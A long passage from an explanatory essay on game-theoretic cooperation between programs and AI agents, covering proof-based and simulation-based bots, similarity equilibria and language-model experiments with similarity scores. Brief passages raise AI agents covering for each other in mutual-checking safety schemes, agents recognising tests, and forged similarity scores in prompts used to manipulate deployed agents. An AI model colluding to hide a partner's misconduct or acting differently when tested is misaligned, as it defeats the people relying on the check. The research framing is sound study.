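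Critch and colleagues also argue that agents need not reason through formal proofs. An agent needs a language rich enough to describe computations, a way to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and the ability to reason about those derivations and the effort they take. They expect any highly general reasoner to be capable of all this. They offer this plausible argument as a reason to expect similar behaviour, but do not present it as a theorem about trained networks. Duclaux and colleagues name bridging the gap between their small programs and large networks as a main task for future work.

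For now, the theory supports cooperation between short programs designed to be readable. It gives little reason to expect that access to each other's weights would lead two language models to cooperate.

### Does reading code lead to the good equilibrium?

Mutual defection remains a program equilibrium, even though code-reading adds better ones. No program can get a payoff above 1 against DefectBot, so a designer who expects the other to submit DefectBot has no reason to submit anything else.

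Reading each other's code does make it easier to leave the equilibrium where everyone defects. Suppose a fraction x of a population runs DupocBot, the rest run DefectBot, and agents are paired at random. DupocBot averages 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, and DefectBot averages 1. DupocBot does better however rare it is, because it loses nothing against DefectBot and gains when it meets another DupocBot.

Tit for tat loses the first round to every defector, so it needs enough partners of its own kind to make up for the loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns a total of 9 against a player who always defects, while another defector would earn 10. Against a tit-for-tat player, it earns 30 and a defector earns 14. Tit for tat therefore does better than defectors only if it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6 per cent.

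DefectBot gets 5 from each unconditional cooperator (CooperateBot), while DupocBot gets only 3. With all three programs present, DupocBot therefore earns more than DefectBot only when DupocBots outnumber CooperateBots. But as long as some defectors remain, CooperateBot earns less than DupocBot, so DupocBots become more common relative to CooperateBots over time.

Duclaux and colleagues tested a larger set of eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The equilibria included full cooperation, full defection and a mixture in which both players cooperated 11/18 of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submitted DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

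The researchers then simulated populations in which a program's share grows when it earns more than average. Every population started with randomly chosen shares and ended in full cooperation. The researchers had filled in the open pairings by assuming that the missing proofs do not fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. With a set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent did.

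These results answer the objection for large populations in which designers copy whatever has worked. They depend on the researchers' choice of programs and assume that searching for proofs uses no computing resources.

Two designers who meet only once have no population to learn from. Their best argument for submitting DupocBot is that it earns at least as much as DefectBot against every partner in the table except CooperateBot. A designer who doubts that the other will cooperate unconditionally therefore has good reason to submit it, but cannot be sure that the other designer will reason the same way.

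Duclaux and colleagues do not think full cooperation is always good. Some safety methods have AI agents check or argue against one another, and in these an agent "defects" by reporting its partner's misconduct. If such agents could read each other's code, the same dynamics would favour agents that cover for each other, which would harm the people relying on the check.

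## Agents that simulate each other before they act

A program could run its partner's code with itself as the opponent and copy the resulting move, rather than look for a proof that the partner will cooperate, as DupocBot does. A partner facing such a program would do best to cooperate.

### Ending the endless loop

If both programs follow this plan, each keeps running the other and neither ever reaches a move.

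Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that later work calls εGroundedFairBot. It has two instructions.

1. With a small probability ε (the Greek letter epsilon), cooperate without looking at the partner.
2. Otherwise, run the partner's program against εGroundedFairBot and copy its move.

Suppose two copies of the program meet and ε is 0.01. The first has a 99 per cent chance of running the second, which in that run has a 99 per cent chance of running the first, and so on. Eventually one of these nested runs hits the 1 per cent case and cooperates without running the other program. The run that started it copies that move, and so does each run above it, up to the real program. No step can introduce a defection, so two copies always cooperate.

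The probability of at least k nested simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏ. Adding these probabilities up for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average number of simulations, (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε is 0.01. In *49*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Oesterheld agreed with Filan (2026) that running so many simulations is wasteful. He suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the number of steps at random, and skip the simulations.

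Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, but εGroundedFairBot needs only one real round because the earlier rounds are simulations.

### How small ε must be

DefectBot gets 5 when εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. This is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is below 1/2. When ε is 0.01, DefectBot gets 1.04 and εGroundedFairBot gets 0.99, so DefectBot gains almost nothing by exploiting it.

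A program that randomises can do better than DefectBot. Suppose it cooperates with probability p and draws a new random number every time it runs. Its move in the simulation and its move in reality are then separate draws, so it will sometimes cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the randomising program averages

1 − p + 4c − pc = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

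The expected payoff is a concave function of p, with a slope of 1 − 3ε at p = 1. Full cooperation is therefore best only if that slope is not negative, which requires ε ≤ 1/3. If ε is 0.4, for example, DefectBot gets 2.6, but a program that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02.

If the other program occasionally defects, it gains 2 each time in the real game. It defects equally often in the simulation, and εGroundedFairBot copies each simulated defection with probability 1 − ε, in which case the other program loses 3. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), which gives the bound. The same inequality, with γ in place of 1 − ε, gives tit for tat's patience threshold of γ ≥ 2/3.

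*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a looser limit of 2/3, but for a game where a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. In that game, defecting gains a player exactly 1 whatever the partner does, so randomising afresh brings no extra advantage.

The same note shows that εGroundedFairBot and DupocBot cooperate. If DupocBot had a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates with it, DupocBot would cooperate, and εGroundedFairBot would then cooperate under either of its instructions. A proof would therefore make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists. PrudentBot also cooperates with εGroundedFairBot if PrudentBot accepts partners that defect against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε instead of with certainty. Designers can therefore choose different methods without talking to each other first, unless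 one chooses CliqueBot.

### Three or more players

With three players, each program would naturally run both of the others. Each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, or 1.98 when ε is 0.01. The average number of runs passes 900 ten levels down and keeps growing.

A run finishes if it cooperates outright, which has probability ε, or if both of the runs it starts finish. The chance h that a run ever finishes therefore satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². When ε is below 1/2, this gives h = ε/(1 − ε), as Cooper and colleagues found. With ε at 0.01, the programs have about a 1 per cent chance of ever making a move.

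Simulating only one randomly chosen partner keeps the number of simulations from exploding. This is enough in some games, such as a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting punishes everyone, but not in games where players must punish a specific defector. If the second player defects in a simulation, she may be punishing the third player for a defection further down the chain, and the first player can't tell from a single simulation who defected first.

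Cooper and colleagues solved the problem by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The program's "time step" is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If it is zero, the program moves at once. Otherwise, the program runs all the programs, including itself, at every earlier time step by giving them the list with one or more numbers removed from the front.

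Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The count is two. Each program first runs all three programs with the list starting at 0.04, where they have to move without seeing anything. It then runs all three with the list starting at 0.35, where they can see those first moves. It makes its real move after seeing both rounds.

This amounts to a repeated game in which only the last round counts and no program can detect which round is last. The programs can therefore use strategies that need a longer memory than tit for tat. With the payoffs used here, two grim trigger programs are in equilibrium when ε ≤ 1/2, which corresponds to the threshold γ ≥ 1/2 in the repeated game.

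Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for these programs. Any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, possibly at random, are the payoffs of some equilibrium of these programs, as long as each player gets strictly more than the minimum the others could hold them to. Because the list is shared, this includes arrangements that need a common coin toss, such as one that decides who gets 5 and who gets 0.

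The number of simulations still grows exponentially with the time step, but most of them are duplicates. A program that stores its results needs to run only one simulation per player at each time step, which keeps the expected running time manageable.

The programs must agree on a source of random numbers. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with different values of ε would still finish, but they would no longer match repeated games neatly. The programs must also punish a player for using private random numbers, since the others cannot reproduce what that player will do.

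### What goes wrong without shared randomness

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to run its simulations with its own. Two programs' simulations of the same player may then produce different behaviour. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces.

If all three pirates cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the other two get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer doesn't help against a defector.

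Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. Each of the other two programs independently detects this in its own simulations three-quarters of the time, so both hire lawyers in only 9/16 of cases. The first pirate gets 9 in those cases and averages 13 in the rest, for an overall average of 10.75, compared with 10 from cooperating. If the other two respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

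Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared randomness, programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation among these pirates. Programs that compare source code, like CliqueBot, can, so simulation alone cannot match Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

The limit does not affect every game. Two εGroundedFairBots cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without a shared list. Cooper and colleagues also recovered a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The charitable funds' dilemma is such a game, because the value of one fund's donation does not depend on what the other does.

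### An agent that may be a simulation

In program games, the designers do the strategic reasoning. An AI agent that reasons for itself may be unable to tell whether it is acting for real or in someone's simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator that puts copies of trading agents into a simulated exchange and fines those that use a harmful strategy. An agent that can't tell the simulated exchange from the real one has a reason to avoid the strategy in both.

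In the trust game, player 1 can send $10 to player 2. The money triples, so player 2 receives $30 and can return some of it, say $15. A selfish player 2 would return nothing, so player 1 sends nothing. Both lose out, because the exchange would have earned player 1 $5 and player 2 $15.

Now suppose player 2 is an AI agent. Player 1 simulates it first and sends real money only if the simulated agent returns $15. The agent sees that it has $30 and has to decide what to do.

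- If the situation is real, returning $15 costs the agent $15.
- If it is a test, returning $15 leads player 1 to send the real money. Assuming the real agent also returns half, it ends up with $15 that it would not otherwise have had.

If t is the probability that the agent is in a test, returning the money gains it $15t − $15(1 − t) on average, which is positive when t is above 1/2. If player 1 always runs one test, the agent faces the choice once in the test and once for real, so t is 1/2 and the agent is indifferent. With two tests, both of which it must pass, t is 2/3 and returning the money gains $5 on average.

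The right value of t, the agent's probability of being in a test, is less clear if player 1 runs a single test only half the time. The agent could be in any of three positions: real and untested, in a test, or real after a test. If these are equally likely, t is 1/3. If the agent instead gives the tested and untested cases a probability of 1/2 each, then splits the tested case equally between its two positions, t is 1/4. Philosophers disagree about which method is right in the Sleeping Beauty problem, an equivalent puzzle.

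Both values of t are below 1/2, which suggests keeping the money. But the agent could compare whole policies instead. If it always returns half, it ends up with $15. If it never returns anything, it gets $30 when there is no test and nothing when there is one, which also averages $15. By this reasoning, the agent is indifferent between the two policies. The two answers differ because the first calculation takes the other copy's choice as fixed, while the second assumes that both copies choose alike.

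In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) studied two agents who watch a simulation of their own Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it. If the simulated agents have nothing to watch, any agent who sees a simulation knows that it is not simulated itself. It then defects, because its move cannot influence what anyone does later.

The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on down, with a 1 per cent chance at each level that the device does not run another. There are then 99 simulated encounters on average for each real one, and an agent cannot tell which kind it is in. An agent gains from defecting only in the real encounter, and defecting in a simulation may lead the agents watching to defect, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues proved that this set-up is equivalent to an infinitely repeated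 game, so it also allows unfair equilibria. For example, one agent might have to accept the other's defection whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

An agent that might be in a simulation also has a reason to cooperate with unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld described to Filan a designer who chooses at random between CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and a program that cooperates only with agents that cooperate with CooperateBot. An agent that meets CooperateBot might be inside the second program's simulation, and if it defects there, the second program will not cooperate with it in the real game.

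### When a test costs money

Simulation takes effort, and a player who expects good behaviour may be tempted to skip it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a version of the trust game in which simulation has a price. Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant made by a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant's code to see what it will do.

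Alice can't test every time in equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she would save money by not testing. In the cooperative equilibrium, she tests with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the assistant without testing it, while Bobble makes it defect 7 per cent of the time. Bobble gets $25,000 from cooperating and averages the same from defecting, which has a one-in-six chance of bringing in $150,000. For Alice, avoiding a 7 per cent risk of losing $100,000 is worth exactly what the test costs.

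On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, whereas both would get nothing if Alice walked away. If the test were cheaper, Bobble would defect less often, and at $1,000 per test the defection rate falls to 1 per cent. Alice would not test more often, however. There is still a bad equilibrium in which Alice expects Bobble to defect and leaves without testing.

Simulation can also make both sides worse off. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two partners could start a profitable business, but one could then simulate the other's choice of password and steal the money. The other partner foresees this and refuses.

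In Alice's case, the test reveals the assistant's exact move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a test that reveals only how often the assistant cooperates. Cooperation earns each side $20,000, and defection costs Alice $100,000. Once she has paid for a test, she will trust any assistant that cooperates at least five times in six, because she then at least breaks even on average. The company therefore has no reason to make the assistant more reliable than that. But Alice then gains too little to cover the cost of testing, so she stops testing, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk away.

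Letting Alice trust the assistant partially, with less to gain and less to lose, can solve this. The assistant then has to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time to earn her full trust, which leaves her enough profit to pay for a cheap test.

### When the partner is a person

A person can play Alice's part and test an AI agent before trusting it. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the company might supply fake code, change the code after sharing it, or not want to reveal trade secrets. The test also works only if the agent can't tell it from reality, which may be harder to arrange as agents become more capable.

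An AI agent cannot test a person in the same way. With no source code to run, εGroundedFairBot cannot carry out its second instruction.

The agent could instead use a statistical model of the person and copy the move it predicts. Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the person cooperates or defects, and ignore the small effect of ε. A person who cooperates averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, because one time in ten the agent wrongly predicts defection and leaves them with 0. A person who defects averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. People with cooperative habits do better than people with uncooperative ones as long as the model's accuracy is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

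Even so, the agent fails the second test of trust, since tit for tat would give a steady cooperator 3 per round. The agent's errors also benefit it, because it gets 5 whenever it wrongly defects on a cooperator.

The incentive is weaker than these averages suggest. A program's simulated and real moves come from the same code, so a designer who makes the program defect in reality also makes it defect in the simulation. But a person's choice today cannot change a prediction the model has already made, so the person gets 1 or 2 more by defecting, whatever the agent is about to do. Even a model that gave the person's exact probability of cooperating might not help, because it would provide only the kind of information that failed to restore trust in the basic game studied by Kovařík and colleagues.

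People also know that they are real. An AI agent holding $30 may have to consider that it is in a test, but a person who receives $30 can spend it. In the model of Kovarik and colleagues, the person is therefore like the agents who have watched a single simulation and know that their choice is final. A person might wonder whether the whole world is a simulation, but that gives them no reason to think that this particular partner is testing them.

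Yet people generally do send and return money in trust-game experiments. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that people may worry about meeting their partner again or about how others will judge them, or may feel that keeping everything is wrong. An agent that needs a person's cooperation has to rely on motives like these, because it cannot make the person unsure whether they are in a simulation, the uncertainty that would lead another program to cooperate.

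## Cooperation between agents that know they are similar

An agent that knows its partner makes decisions the same way it does can use its own reasoning to predict what the partner will do, without reading or running any code. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this is enough to justify cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Hofstadter's argument

The best-known version is in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), which includes Hofstadter's June 1983 column for *Scientific American*. He had asked twenty friends by letter to choose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect. Each friend's choice applied against all nineteen others, with the payoffs used here, in dollars. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

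He argued as follows.

1. The players are all rational, know this about each other, and face the same problem.
2. If reasoning settles what to do, it settles it the same way for all of them, just as two children who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39.
3. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects.
4. Each player gets more if everyone cooperates.
5. A rational player therefore cooperates.

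Hofstadter called players who reason like this, and who count on the others to do the same, superrational. They do best here by always cooperating, because if two players both cooperate with probability p, each averages 1 + 3p − p², which is highest when p is 1. In some other games they should randomise. Suppose twenty people can each apply for a billion dollars, but nobody gets it unless exactly one person applies. Superrational players each apply with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that somebody wins.

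Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the cooperators had other reasons for their choice. One had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh, who defected, assumed that the others thought as he did. He was inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, so he predicted that about a third of the players would cooperate, which was nearly right. He then defected, because defecting pays more against any fixed number of cooperators. He had used his similarity to the others to predict their choices but treated his own choice as independent of theirs.

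The experiment is evidence against the second premise for people, since twenty bright people did not all reason to the same answer. The premise is much more likely to hold for two copies of a program that receive the same input. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may well use copies of the same agent to act for them.

### Evidence or cause

Philosophers who agree that the players will choose alike still disagree about whether each player should therefore cooperate. The two main positions differ over what an agent should calculate.

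Under evidential decision theory, an agent compares the outcomes it expects given each choice. Suppose the partner makes the same choice with probability p and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3p, and defecting has an expected payoff of p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

An agent that follows causal decision theory judges each choice by what it would cause. Its choice can't affect its partner's, so it expects to do better by defecting, even if the partner is an exact copy.

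The strongest argument for the causal side is that an action can be a sign of something good without helping to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". Suppose a gene causes both heart attacks and late rising. Getting up early would be a sign of good health, but doing it to protect one's heart would be a mistake, because it wouldn't change the risk of a heart attack. Cooperating because it is a sign that one's twin will cooperate looks like the same mistake.

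An evidential reasoner can reply that the cases differ. Someone with the gene presumably feels the urge to stay in bed, and once they have noticed the urge, they learn nothing more about their genes by getting up anyway. An agent facing its copy has no such earlier sign, because what the copy will do depends on reasoning the agent hasn't finished.

The case for evidential decision theory is strongest for exact doubles. Leslie (1991) imagines a double in another half of the universe who throws a stone whenever he does. He calls his influence over the double "quasi-causing", which he grants isn't true causation but considers just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds that defenders of the causal theory must accept the awkward result that rational agents sometimes choose an act they find less desirable than another one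 available to them. In a prisoner's dilemma, two evidential copies get 3 each, while two causal copies get 1 each. Defenders of the causal theory reply that the evidential agents were lucky in their partners, and that either would have got 5 by defecting. But an exact copy would have defected too, so neither could have got 5.

The dispute is an older one about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that you will turn down another thousand in plain view. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, observed that the ideal way to predict someone is to build a replica of them and see what it does. A twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma is such a replica, and its choice determines whether the million is there.

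Philosophers have not settled the question, so designers can't assume that two highly rational agents will agree on the answer. But a designer who installs the same program on both sides can avoid the question, because choosing the program causes both moves. Both theories then recommend a program that cooperates with its copy.

### When agents see only how different they are

Two designers who write their own programs need a condition for cooperation that is less strict than the programs being exact copies. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study a game in which each designer submits a policy. Before it moves, each policy receives one number measuring how differently the two policies make this decision. At the extreme, CliqueBot cooperates only when that number is zero.

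In their main example, a player who defects alone gets 4 instead of 5. Each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than it. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both designers choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so the reported difference never exceeds 1 and both policies always cooperate and get 3 each.

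Suppose one designer lowers her threshold to 3/4 to defect more. The gap becomes 1/4. Her policy cooperates half the time, but the partner's policy also receives a larger difference and cooperates only three-quarters of the time. She averages 2.75, less than before. No other threshold makes her better off either, so full cooperation is an equilibrium.

Full cooperation depends on how much a lone defector gets. If she gets 5, the same change earns her about 3.13, and full cooperation breaks down. Two equal thresholds can then sustain cooperation by each policy at most two-thirds of the time, for an average payoff of about 2.56. Permanent defection is an equilibrium in both versions.

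Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a difference signal can support the same outcomes as full access to code, including lopsided ones if it is designed to, even if its only values are "same" and "different". They also proved that a more natural signal rules out lopsided outcomes in symmetric games where each player's move contributes separately to the payoffs, so the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Such a signal must give copies the lowest values, treat the players alike, and carry little information when its value is high. The proof does not cover the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because defecting there gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

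Finding these equilibria by learning is harder. Neural networks were trained on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player scores −1 under full cooperation and −5 under full defection. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks ended up defecting, with an average score of −5.26. An agent benefits from cooperating with similar policies only if its partner also does so, which a randomly initialised partner does not.

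So the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against a copy of itself and against random networks. After this training, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation, and the average over all the runs was −2.77. The networks had cooperated almost fully before they were paired, but quickly became less cooperative afterwards. As with M-FOS, the designers' training schedule did much to determine which equilibrium the networks reached.

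### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define a solution that applies to the agents themselves. Two players use the same strategy, and a player considering a change assumes that the partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise carry on as before. The pair is in a similarity equilibrium if no change looks worthwhile on that assumption. When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. The players must use the shared strategy with the highest payoff when b is 1.

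When both players cooperate, each gets 3. If one switches to defection and the partner follows with probability b, the switcher gets 1 if the partner follows and 5 if not, or 5 − 4b on average. Switching therefore doesn't help when b is at least 1/2. When both defect, each gets 1. A player who switches to cooperation gets 3 if the partner follows and 0 if not, or 3b on average, so switching doesn't help when b is at most 1/3.

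The full definition also allows a player to switch only some of the time, and this makes the conditions stricter.

| | Against outright switches | Against occasional switches too |
|---|---|---|
| **Mutual cooperation is stable if b is at least** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Mutual defection is stable if b is at most** | 1/3 | 1/4 |

A cooperator that occasionally defects gains 2 each time, because its partner is nearly always still cooperating. Each matching defection by the partner reduces the cooperator's payoff by 3, and these happen b times as often as its own defections. Cooperation is stable only if 2 ≤ 3b, the same inequality as for tit for tat's patience threshold, with b in place of γ.

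When b is between 1/4 and 2/3, the players cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b). At b = 1/2 this is two-thirds, which agrees with the threshold game above, where the partner's cooperation fell half as fast as the designer's own. Above 2/3, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium. Enough similarity therefore removes the problem of equilibrium selection, which repetition and code-reading both leave unsolved.

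Similarity can also support cooperation in other games. In a Stag Hunt that pays 5 for hunting stag together and 3 for hunting hare, hunting hare stops being stable once b, the degree of similarity, exceeds 3/5. In a four-price version of the Traveler's Dilemma, the highest price is the only similarity equilibrium when b is above 2/3. But that game has no similarity equilibrium when b is between 2/5 and 1/2, so moderately similar agents get no guidance.

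The earlier evidential calculation gave a threshold of 5/7 because it assumed that a partner who doesn't match does the opposite. Here, a partner who doesn't follow doesn't change its action. Knowing that two agents are "60 per cent similar" is not enough to tell which assumption is right. A committed causal reasoner would not cooperate at any value of b. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept mainly as a description of how language models behave.

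### What language models do with a similarity score

They tested it on nine language models and five games, with ten samples per decision. They told each model to maximise its own points, gave it a percentage for how similarly the two agents reason about strategic problems, and said the other agent could see this percentage too. Their Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which puts the switch from defection to cooperation at b = 1/2.

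When the prompt did not mention similarity, the modern models defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and cooperated fully at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o, the one old model, mixed cooperation and defection at every similarity level.

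The models that cooperated did so mostly for their own gain. Their written reasoning rarely showed concern for the joint payoff, while superrational arguments became common as the similarity score rose. At 100 per cent similarity, GPT 5.4 mini agreed that both players would reach the same conclusion, but it had already concluded that defection was the better move, so similarity only made it more certain that its partner would defect too.

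Hofstadter noticed that players who know they are similar can come to doubt one another. In a dilemma suggested by his friend Bob Wolf, twenty people each get $1,000 if nobody presses a button. If anyone presses, those who pressed get $100 each and the rest get nothing. A player who wavers slightly may infer that the other nineteen are wavering too. Once each of them has about an 11 per cent chance of pressing, refraining pays no more on average than pressing, and a player who sees this has a reason to press. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought clever players were more prone to it.

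The similarity equilibrium predicted some of the models' behaviour well. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of a partner's cooperation, the predicted similarity threshold for cooperation fell from 50 per cent to 20 and then 10. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 then cooperated almost fully once similarity scores reached 10 to 30 per cent. The equilibrium predicted behaviour less well in a three-player public goods game, where the threshold was still 50 per cent but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time.

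The prompt's wording also affected cooperation. When it described the same score as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0 per cent, and Claude Haiku never cooperated.

### Why the signal is easy to forge

A score is a good reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the partner will act. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which test the score came from. The tests ranged from decision-theory problems and moral dilemmas to a questionnaire on career interests. The researchers also urged the models in the prompt to think hard about the test's relevance, but cooperation hardly changed with the test.

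Two of the "tests" were coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process made for each agent. Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated more when the random sequences matched more closely. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the similarity score as uninformative in these cases, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when it was 100 per cent.

A similarity score in a prompt is easy to forge because it doesn't depend on how the partner behaves. If a program that always defects got "90 per cent similar" into the prompt, most of the models tested would cooperate with it, and it would earn 5 each time under the payoffs used here. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could be used to manipulate deployed agents. This trick fails in the game that Oesterheld and colleagues studied because the signal there depends on the policy that plays, so a designer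 who makes a policy defect more also makes it look more different.

A similarity score can also mislead when it is reported honestly. Two agents that each defect 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other, will make the same choice in 82 per cent of cases. But neither becomes more likely to cooperate when the other does, so b is zero.

Letting the models judge similarity did not solve the problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, their answers differed so much that the measured similarity scores led to almost universal defection. The average payoff was 1.02, while mutual cooperation would have yielded 2. When the models instead rated each other after reading the other's answers and explanations, they judged themselves much more alike, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. This was better for these models, but a defector that could write a familiar-sounding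 explanation would benefit from the same generous ratings. Kundu and colleagues mention later work by Meulemans and colleagues in which models infer similarity from records of play. Those records would be harder for a defector to fake, because it would have to cooperate to build a good one.

### Do toy dilemmas say anything about advanced agents?

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that experiments like these cannot give robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are too simple, they probably appear in the models' training data, and small changes in wording affect the results. Current agents may cooperate because they are poor at pursuing goals, in which case their cooperation would be falsely reassuring. They may also recognise that they are being tested.

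The results for Claude Haiku support her claim. Its cooperation rose and fell with the score under one prompt, rose steadily under another, and disappeared under a third. The researchers also chose models partly for their cost and ran them at low reasoning effort. For these reasons, the cooperation rates should not be treated as forecasts.

The best reply draws on Tilli's own proposal to study one property of an agent at a time, such as the decision theory it follows, and to use simulated games to check predictions about that property. The payoff experiments come close to this, because they isolate the response to similarity and compare it with a formula for where the switch should occur. A model that was merely repeating a textbook answer or being agreeable would have been unlikely to move its threshold when the payoffs changed.

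Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to have more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. Stronger agents might therefore be more willing to cooperate with their near-copies, though the evaluations measured answers to a questionnaire, not moves in a game. Stronger agents might also examine where a score comes from, and could then stop being swayed by random numbers.

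### People and similarity

People also cooperate more with those who seem similar to them. In *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, Fischer and Savranevski (2023) paired 504 students in a laboratory. Partners sat side by side, guessed whether sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or a tossed coin, and saw some of each other's answers. Each pair then played one of three games once, in separate cubicles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 64.5 per cent of the students who rated their partner as relatively similar cooperated, compared with 46.8 per cent of the others.

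However, the students gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have decided that the partner was like them because they had just cooperated. The researchers varied the payoffs but not similarity, and cooperation fell from 73.6 to 43.5 per cent when the payoff for mutual defection was 12 instead of 4. They attributed this to a higher similarity threshold, but it may only show that people cooperate less when mutual defection is less bad for them.

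Even a very slight sign of similarity can affect how people behave. In Chierchia and Coricelli (2015), *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination*, players knew only which of three trait words the other person identified with, and this still affected how readily they tried to coordinate. Kundu and colleagues cite an older finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. A birthday is no more useful for predicting a person's next decision than a coin toss is for predicting a language model's. People may simply feel warmer towards those who resemble them, which would require no evidential reasoning.

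None of these experiments paired a person with a machine. An agent that cooperates only above a certain similarity score would probably give a person a low score, and the person could do little to raise it. The score measures whether two players decide alike, not whether either is trustworthy. Someone who intends to cooperate whatever happens would still meet defection and get 0, or could defect too and get 1. Tit for tat would treat the same person better, so the agent fails the second test of trust.

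A high similarity score would not be much better if nobody could verify it. A person could answer the same questionnaires as a language model and agree with it 90 per cent of the time, but those answers don't determine what the person does next, whereas a submitted policy has to play as written. A careful agent would have to disregard the person's score, because anyone could exploit an agent that accepted it by filling in the right answers. Most people would have no score at all, and without one the modern models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments nearly always defected.

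## When one player cannot be read

Proofs, simulations and similarity scores all let an agent respond to what its partner is about to do. A person partnered with an agent can read the agent's code or the policy its developer has published, or ask an expert to read it, but has no code for the agent to read.

### What code-reading agents do with a person

Suppose a person and an agent play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The person has read the agent's code, and the agent knows nothing about the person. The table shows what happens if the person makes whichever move has the higher payoff for them.

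| Agent's rule | Agent's move | Person's best reply | Payoffs (agent, person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only with a proof that the partner cooperates (DupocBot) | Defects | Defect | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate unless there is a proof that the partner defects (CupodBot) | Cooperates | Defect | 0, 5 |
| Cooperate first, then copy the partner (tit for tat) | Cooperates | Defect | 0, 5 |
| Wait for the person's move, then copy it | Same as the person's | Cooperate | 3, 3 |

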